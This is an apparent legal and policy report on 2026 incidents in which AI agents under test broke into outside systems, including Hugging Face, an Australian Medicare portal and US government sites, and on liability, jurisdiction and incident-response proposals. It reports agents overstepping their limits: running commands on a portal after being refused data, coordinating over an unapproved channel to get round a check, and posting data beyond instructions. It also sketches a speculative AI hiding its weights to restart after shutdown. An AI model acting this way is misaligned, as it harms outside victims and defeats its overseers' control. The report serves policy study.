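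Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC need not prove intent, but it would have to explain how a break-in at a company injured consumers. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objects to treating AI systems as people. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. This describes a user who orders a hack better than it describes what happened in July. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic* reports that Ferguson also warned, more relevantly, that developers whose security tests end in attacks could be liable for the damage.

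### When a contractor runs the test

In the July incident, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and tester. In other incidents, more than one company held these roles. Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and Google also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. Several of these breaches happened in tests run by Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to measure what their models can do.

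A developer in such a case knows the model best and decides whether to switch off its safeguards. The contractor usually builds the test environment, so it is better placed to notice an open internet connection. A victim can protect only its own systems. Courts could divide responsibility according to what each party knew and could have changed.

A company that hires an independent contractor is generally liable for its own carelessness but not for the contractor's. If a developer knows that its model tends to escape from test environments and doesn't warn the contractor, the developer is negligent. If the contractor gets the warning and leaves a network connection open anyway, most of the fault is the contractor's. Courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work such as blasting, where a company can't avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor. A victim could argue that testing a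 model's hacking ability without safeguards is also inherently dangerous.

Suppose a break-in causes a Californian company $2 million in compensable economic loss. A jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the tester, 30 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the victim, which had ignored a known flaw in its software. The victim can recover $1.8 million, and California law lets it collect the full amount from either defendant. If it collects from the developer, the developer must then try to recover the tester's $1.2 million share. This rule protects the victim if the tester is a small contractor that can't pay. The developer and tester can agree in advance how to divide liability between them, but their contract doesn't bind the victim. Under AB 316, each can argue that the other was at fault, but neither can use as a defence the claim that the model caused the harm autonomously.

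How much responsibility falls on the victim is open to dispute. Bonta's complaint says that internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments. That seems right for defences against attacks that only an advanced model could find, but less so for basic precautions that would also have kept out an ordinary thief.

A tester's share of the responsibility could be much larger than 60 per cent. When the UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against outsiders in late July, the institute had chosen the test conditions, and the developers had only supplied the models.

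### Was the attack a "predictable result"?

Bonta calls the July attack predictable and blames it on OpenAI's culture. If he is right, Matthias's responsibility gap largely disappears in this case, because Matthias's argument depends on a machine behaving in ways its makers couldn't foresee.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee some kind of escape, because there were warning signs in May and June and the company was measuring how well its models could break into software. But few people would have guessed that hundreds of agents would organise themselves over an unapproved channel to get round a cheating check that didn't exist. "Entirely foreseeable" is therefore too strong, but negligence law doesn't require anyone to foresee such details, just as the officers in *Dorset Yacht* didn't have to know which boat the boys would take.

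Events also look more predictable once they have happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. Of those told that the flood was a future risk, 24 per cent thought the city should pay for the precaution. Of those told that it had already happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to take it. A jury in a case against OpenAI would be prone to the same bias. The best protection is evidence from before 11 July, such as internal messages about the May escape and the cost of stopping the tests.

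OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has this problem could mean that all of them have been careless, in which case negligence law already covers them. It could also mean that good care isn't yet enough to contain the most capable agents, so the choice to criticise is the decision to run them at all. People are still responsible for that decision, but a careful developer probably wouldn't have to pay damages unless courts accepted something like Weil's argument or legislators changed the law.

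However strong a claim is, a court can rule on it only if someone sues. Clément Delangue said that Hugging Face lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

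## Which authorities and which countries have jurisdiction

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so US police and courts could deal with the July intrusion without another country's help. But about three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. When Australian officials found out, they had to establish whether Australian law applied to a company in San Francisco and which of their agencies should handle the matter.

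*Jurisdiction* is a state's authority over a person, a place or an event. An agency's *mandate* is the kind of event its government has told it to deal with. A New Zealand detective has a mandate to investigate burglaries, but New Zealand has no jurisdiction over a burglary in Sydney. A fisheries inspector in Sydney works where the burglary happened but has no mandate to investigate it.

A state can often make laws that apply to people abroad, and try those people if they enter its territory. But it can't send its police to search an office in another country unless that country agrees.

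An AI model has no nationality, and copies of it can run in several countries at once. A country's jurisdiction therefore comes from its link to the company that developed or ran the model, to the servers or to the victim. If a Californian company runs an agent on rented servers in Norway and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Brazil, the United States can regulate the company, Norway can switch off the servers, and Brazil can treat the break-in as a crime on its territory.

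### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. In June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI told an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal.

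The portal is an old website where researchers look up aggregate figures. The agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the site refused it certain information.

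OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tips about security flaws, where Services Australia's staff found it the next day. On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

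Australian agencies had different mandates, although the country's jurisdiction was never the problem inside the government. On 19 September, a ministerial adviser asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that it hadn't, because the first effort had been to get the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". Officials had rated the breach low impact, and according to a briefing for the minister, it had no regulatory implications.

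Parliament had appointed a committee on 20 August to review whether existing laws were adequate for AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). On 6 October, the committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who travelled to Sydney although it could not have forced a witness in San Francisco to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, and had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

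Nobody has been prosecuted. In September, a taskforce began considering whether anyone had committed an offence, and Albanese said the investigation would look at whether to refer the matter to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Government sources already thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to an ABC report relayed by the Russian news site The Insider. In early November, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened a criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage.

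### Territory and effects

Under the *territorial principle*, a state can apply its criminal law to an offence that happens wholly or partly on its territory. The United States could claim jurisdiction over the Medicare breach because OpenAI ran the agent from there. So could Australia, because the agent entered and changed an Australian government system.

The *effects principle* goes further and covers conduct that takes place entirely abroad but has substantial consequences at home, as when foreign companies secretly agree to raise the price of a country's imports. Australia hardly needs this principle for the Medicare breach, but might need it if AI agents operated from California broke into a server in Singapore and an Australian hospital lost its records.

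Under international law, a country can have jurisdiction over harm that the person responsible didn't intend. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch for negligence, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927 because the officer's negligence had taken effect on a Turkish ship. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, but the court's reasoning about where an offence takes place is still influential.

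Some versions of the effects principle involve intent. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), a US appeals court held that American competition law covered agreements made abroad if the parties meant to affect US imports and did affect them. A court would struggle to apply this version to autonomous misbehaviour, since nobody at the developer meant to affect anything abroad. The territorial principle avoids this difficulty if the agent broke into a computer in the victim's country.

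### Which Australian laws could reach OpenAI

Australia's Criminal Code covers computer offences committed wholly outside the country if a result of the conduct occurs in Australia. When the accused is foreign and acted wholly abroad, the attorney-general must consent to the prosecution. The accused also has a defence if the conduct isn't an offence where it took place, but this may not help someone who acted in the United States, which has its own hacking statute.

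Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies two offences that could apply to incidents like these. Section 478.1 covers intentional access to restricted data by someone who knows the access is unauthorised. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes to data, and the agent's test file could count as one. But the prosecution would have to show that the accused knew the change was unauthorised and was at least reckless about impairing the data. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences, which raise the same problem of intent as the US hacking statute.

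The Code does have one rule that makes companies easier to convict than in the United States. A court can find that a company authorised an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI tolerated AI agents getting past barriers in its tests. But the Code normally requires an employee, officer or agent in the legal sense to have carried out the prohibited act, and software is none of these. The prosecutor would therefore have to argue that OpenAI's employees caused the access by running the test.

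The Privacy Act can apply to foreign companies that do business in Australia, but it protects personal information, and there is no evidence that the agent reached any. The Act requires the organisation that held the data to notify people of a data breach. If the agent had seen patient records, Services Australia could therefore have had to report the breach, but OpenAI, whose agent broke in, would not have.

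Consumer law is easier to apply to companies abroad. In 2017, an Australian appeals court upheld a penalty of 3 million Australian dollars against Valve, an American company that sells video games online, for misleading Australian customers about refunds. A similar claim against OpenAI would require proof that it made misleading statements to Australians about how safely it tests its models, but not that anyone intended the Medicare breach.

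No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that notifying victims was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that such a duty might have the same 72-hour deadline as other Australian laws. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August.

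On 10 November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

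This offence would remove the need to prove that a developer intended a break-in, but it wouldn't bring anyone in California to an Australian court. Extradition between the two countries generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both. Fines and licences may work better against a company with staff and plans in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with large data-centre projects awaiting government clearance, and the experts TimesLIVE consulted thought planning authorities might consider the breach when assessing such applications. They also expected stricter rules to strain relations with Washington, which has already criticised Australia's regulation of social media.

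### OpenAI agents on US government sites

On 25 September, the day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two cases. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys (codes that let programs request data) but gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), agents took public information and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions.

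The SEC said that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

These agencies and the evidence were both in the United States. If federal investigators suspected a crime, they could ask a US judge for a warrant covering OpenAI's records. Federal departments also have inspectors general, who can subpoena a company's documents when investigating the department's own programmes, without first showing probable cause of a crime. Australian investigators would need American help to compel OpenAI to disclose the same records in San Francisco.

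The problem of intent remains even within one country. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to enter a non-public federal computer, even if the intruder takes nothing, but the access must be intentional. Most of what the agents are known to have done on federal sites also involved information open to everyone.

### Police cooperation when nobody intended the access

The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, which the United States and Australia have joined. Article 2 requires each country to make it a crime to intentionally access a computer system "without right". Article 12 also requires countries to hold companies liable when poor supervision makes a computer crime possible, but only if a natural person committed the crime for the company's benefit, so it may not cover a careless AI test.

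Cross-border help is easiest to get at the start, when nobody knows who or what broke in. Police can ask another member country to help investigate a suspected crime without having to prove it first. They can also use a 24-hour contact network to ask for logs to be preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare a fuller request. If Australia had discovered the Medicare breach in June, it would have had ample reason to make such a request because it would not yet have known who or what the intruder was.

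The basis for requesting help from another country weakens as investigators learn that no person intended the access. US search warrants require probable cause even when the request comes from abroad. The convention also lets countries cooperate on electronic evidence of other crimes, so if Australia created a "failure to prevent" offence, its police could make a request under it. But the United States could refuse if it had no equivalent crime. The bill that Hawley and Murphy announced in October might create one if Congress passed it.

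A newer agreement between Australia and the United States, in force since 2024, lets police in one country send orders for data directly to communications companies in the other. It would not help much with the Medicare breach, because it covers only offences that carry at least three years in prison, and section 478.1 carries two. Australia also can't use it to target Americans or people in the United States, which would rule out most of OpenAI's staff.

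Some cooperation doesn't depend on a crime. The Budapest Convention allows police to obtain data stored in another member country if the person with authority over it agrees, and OpenAI was willing to brief Australian officials. US law also lets the FTC collect evidence for foreign agencies investigating practices similar to those the FTC handles. A foreign consumer regulator could therefore get help investigating misleading safety promises even if its police could not get help with the break-in.

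### When a state is responsible

A government may also want to complain to the other government. The standard rules on when a state is responsible are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), adopted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. It is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

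The threshold for control is high. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels known as the contras. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because the country had not been shown to control the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, the US government is not responsible for what OpenAI's agents do just because the company is American.

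The UK AI Security Institute is different because it is part of the British government. When agents in its July tests acted against outsiders, their conduct was probably attributable to Britain, even though nobody at the institute wanted it. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent. Whether intent matters depends on which obligation a state has broken. Trying to slip code into a public software project may not break any obligation. Britain has long doubted that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty without breaking some more specific rule.

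A state can also be responsible for failing to stop harm by private actors. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel off Albania damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. States have a duty, known as *due diligence*, not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

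Due diligence suits autonomous misbehaviour because it depends on what a government knew and did, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. It gives no grounds for holding the United States responsible for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August and nothing suggests that US officials knew earlier. But if a developer told the FBI that its agents were inside a foreign hospital's network, and officials neither stopped them nor warned the hospital, the case would look much more like Corfu. Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Germany and Japan say it does, while Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish such a rule.

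### Does an armed attack require intent?

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an *armed attack* occurs. Lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation qualifies by comparing its scale and effects with those of a serious conventional attack. Neither the Medicare breach nor the Hugging Face intrusion came close to this level, but an AI system that disabled a country's air traffic control and caused several crashes might reach it.

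The case most often cited for an intent requirement is *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker in 1987 and a mine damaged an American warship in 1988. The International Court of Justice was not satisfied that Iran was responsible for either incident. It also observed that the missile could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and that there was no proof that another mine, which hit a different ship, had been laid to harm American vessels.

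The court was examining whether the United States had proved its case. It did not lay down a general rule that an attacker must have meant to hit the victim state, though some lawyers infer one. Such a rule would also have odd results, because a country could scatter mines across a busy shipping lane and argue that it had not attacked anyone in particular.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, considered a closer case, in which one state spies on another and unexpectedly causes serious damage. Most of the experts, who were convened by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, thought intent was irrelevant, so the operation could be an armed attack if its effects were grave enough. Others were unwilling to call it an armed attack. The manual doesn't bind governments, though many of their lawyers consult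 it.

Even on the majority's view, the victim can use force only if it is necessary. If agents have escaped from a foreign government's test and that government is shutting them down, bombing its data centre would be hard to justify. It is also unclear whose intent would count if intent did matter. An agent might deliberately target a power grid when the officials running the agent had intended only a simulation.

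### What a victim state may do

A victim state can always protect its own networks, and it can ask the host state or the company to switch the agents off. Its options against servers abroad depend on how serious the harm is and whether another state is responsible.

| Response | Example | When it is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Expelling diplomats or withdrawing optional cooperation | At any time, if it breaks no legal obligation |
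| Countermeasures | Disrupting a server in a way that would otherwise be unlawful | After another state breaks international law, to make it comply |
| Necessity | Disabling a server to stop a disaster | In grave and imminent peril, if there is no other way |
| Self-defence | Using force against the source | After an armed attack, if force is necessary and proportionate |

Countermeasures must target the responsible state and must not involve force. If a private company's agents cause the harm, the victim state would first have to show that the conduct is attributable to the host state or that the host state failed in a duty such as due diligence. Australia had no obvious basis for countermeasures over Medicare, and the agent had finished its work months earlier anyway.

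The plea of necessity is the closest match for an AI system that nobody admits to controlling, because the victim state doesn't have to show that any other state did wrong. In 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters and leaked oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and the International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. A country whose hospitals were failing might make the same argument for disabling a foreign server if its owner could not be reached. The argument would fail if a telephone call would have worked, or if switching off the server endangered hospitals elsewhere.

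### Claims that an AI acted alone

A government could order a cyberattack and then claim that its AI acted on its own. This would be a poor legal defence if a ministry or military unit ran the system. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, so the claim comes close to admitting responsibility. It might still help the government if the victim's lawyers believed that an armed attack requires intent, and it could make other countries reluctant to impose sanctions.

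The claim is more useful if the agents nominally belong to a private company, because the victim would then have to prove that the government had instructed or controlled the company. Officials could also avoid leaving a written order by giving agents a vague goal, switching off their safeguards and letting them find a rival's port network. This would be an attack if the officials wanted the break-in, but the transcripts might look much like those from an honest test.

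A victim can look for circumstantial evidence of whether the accused state intended the theft. Relevant facts include whether the target was more useful to an intelligence service than to an AI agent trying to pass a test, whether the state later used the stolen information, and how quickly it stopped the agents. The accused state has the best evidence, the agents' instructions and transcripts, but it could alter them before sharing them. Letting outsiders examine the original records would be more convincing, though few governments would allow this for a military system.

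Honest claims may not be believed either. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its intelligence officers had used outdated maps and identified the wrong building. China's government rejected the explanation, although the United States apologised and later paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 25 September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, described in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). One government could use the channel to warn the other that agents had escaped, identify the affected systems and say when it expected to stop the agents. A warning before the victim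 noticed would be fairly good evidence of an accident, since a government conducting a secret operation has little reason to reveal it.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when each agreed to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. But governments can't verify each other's statements through a channel alone, and a dishonest government could use it to deliver a false explanation sooner. A channel also works only if officials answer, and in February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

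### Who claimed a role in the United States

US authorities all had jurisdiction over OpenAI in 2026, but each had a different mandate:

| Body | Role in 2026 | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department and FBI | Said they would pursue crimes involving AI | Federal criminal law |
| FTC | Investigated AI companies | Unfair or deceptive practices |
| Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley | Held a hearing on rogue agents | Oversight and new legislation |
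| California's Office of Emergency Services | Received developers' reports of critical safety incidents | SB 53 |
| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI over the attacks | State law on unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Florida's attorney general | Sought an injunction against OpenAI | State consumer protection law |
| Super Intelligence Force | Began reviewing federal policy and incident reporting | Instructions from the president |

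A single event can fall within several of these mandates, and one inquiry doesn't usually stop another. PPD-41 divides the work of responding to cyber incidents among federal agencies, but it doesn't determine which state or regulator may sue a developer afterwards. Owning an affected website doesn't give an agency regulatory power. The SEC, for example, can secure its own systems and report a suspected crime, but it can't tell OpenAI how to test agents because its mandate is to regulate securities markets.

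President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other leaders are the FTC chair, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures, then recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers.

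The White House has not published detailed information about the group, so some of what is known comes from press accounts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. The group has 120 days to report to Trump, which would be about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

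No published document gives the Super Intelligence Force power to subpoena a company, search its offices or halt a test. Its members keep the powers of their own agencies, so the FTC can continue its investigation whatever the group recommends. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

A president may be able to require some reports without a new statute. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend a similar order for AI incidents if Congress has kept the relevant powers in force, but a developer might challenge it in court and a later president could withdraw it.

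## Arguments for and against a separate incident category

The police, regulators and diplomats who dealt with the incidents of 2026 had to use categories made for other events. Lawmakers could create a category for autonomous misbehaviour, with its own response plan. That would help only if responders should act differently once they know no person is behind an event. Some of the best evidence on this comes from crisis exercises, in which officials and analysts choose a response to a fictional event.

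### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had different players. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security.

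In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

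The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected source | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

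The players thought these responses were incompatible. A president can't easily mobilise forces against China and, in the same week, ask Chinese engineers to help shut down networks. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore alienate the country whose help the United States would need in the second turn.

Some measures seemed worthwhile whatever the cause, and the players called these "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can do most of these at home. The cause mattered most for what the United States would do to other countries or with them.

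In the second turn, players in every run wanted to counterattack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional.

The RAND exercise is limited as evidence. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials. One run had only one official among its 12 players. RAND chose a scenario about loss of control, so the results are not evidence of how likely one is. The players also learned the true cause from a briefing, whereas real responders may never learn it. Most importantly, no group played with a separate incident category in place, so nobody can compare decisions made with and without one. RAND planned later runs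 in which players might have a way to attribute the attack quickly or a ready-made response plan, which would be a better test.

Hugging Face was in a situation similar to the first turn in July 2026. Neil Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that the company believed it was under criminal attack until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. But its repairs and its police report were worth making whoever the intruder was, and it faced no decision like the Taiwan Strait one that it could have got wrong.

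### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch ran three similar exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, anyone could download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer limit the harm by pressuring one company.

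Human criminals were behind the attacks in the scenario, but the players still spent time debating what they were facing. They couldn't agree on how bad the attacks had to be to count as a national crisis. A severity threshold agreed in advance might have settled that question, but a category for autonomous misbehaviour would not have. The American players mainly needed to know who was responsible, while the European players needed to know when to act.

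Both groups relied on AI companies for information. Shamir and colleagues found that governments could not reliably evaluate the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to share. Acting against the developer was also politically awkward for the players, because it meant admitting that the government had backed a company it failed to govern. A real government in that position might prefer a label that blames the model.

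### Proposals that already sort AI incidents

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

Agreeing on a definition may be difficult. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some definitions apply only if there is no clear way to regain control, whereas the one in a bill by Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in the wrong language.

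Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control instead. *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and *strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The July intrusion would be a deviation. They worry that using the same term for minor and catastrophic events will cause false alarms and make people sceptical of the serious danger.

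#### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) links each type of loss-of-control incident to a different response. Loss of control is *accidental* if it results from how systems interact or how much people depend on them, as when many AI systems compete for electricity faster than people can intervene. It is *adversarial* if an AI system intentionally works against human control, so neither type requires a hostile person.

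For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on US stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. They work because the problem ends once the systems are disconnected. An adversarial system may adapt, so officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the danger is over. The measures also depend on severity:

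| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and limits on computing | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

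Gruetzemacher wants responders to contain an adversarial AI system and then eliminate the threat before they restore normal service. He illustrates why with a speculative scenario in which the system has hidden pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, together with a program that monitors the news. The program restarts the system when it finds reports that governments are lifting their restrictions.

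July's intrusion is hard to place in this scheme. Gruetzemacher lists unplanned coordination between AI systems as a cause of accidental loss of control, and the agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned. But they also adapted when defenders blocked them, and he treats adversarial systems differently because they adapt. He acknowledges he hasn't worked out how responders would tell accidental from adversarial cases when they detect an incident. His framework also covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas OpenAI could switch off its agents once it knew where they were.

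#### A national-security incident regime

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega (2025) avoids the question of intent. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a document arguing that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would be an incident. If a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur break into a power station's computers, evidence that it had done so would be reportable.

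The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require AI companies to improve their safety procedures. Ortega models this proposal on industries in which companies report failures before anyone is hurt. In 2024, for example, the operator of an American nuclear plant reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

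This regime would cover both criminal misuse and autonomous misbehaviour. However, Ortega limits it to models that companies have released to the public, so it would miss an incident like July's, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. He notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had been required to claim that its test environment was isolated, the unauthorised internet access in late May would have weakened that claim more than a month before the break-in.

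Another weakness is that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible. To counter this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each document before release.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause. Another calls for immediate escalation if a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Of the ten test incidents, a state espionage campaign that used AI qualified for escalation, while an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goal received only an alert. The criteria sort incidents by danger and spread, so a human-directed event can rank above an autonomous one.

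### What a separate category could do

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the July intrusion the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Three practical differences might justify a new category, though novelty alone does not.

Responders may have to stop every running copy of an agent. Unlike arresting a burglar, ending one agent's run may leave others on the same model running, and anyone with access to the model can start more. It can also be very important to search beyond the first known incident, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed its past runs. A separate category could give the developer a standing duty to stop all similar runs and check earlier ones. If customers or cloud providers also ran the model, an official could contact all of them at once.

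Rivals may also need to work together. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs said that the United States would need other countries' help against a rogue agent, including China's, and wanted a private channel for arranging it. The channel the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve this purpose. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that complete improvisation would be too slow in an AI crisis, and recommends preparing tools for specific situations so that countries don't have to negotiate a treaty first.

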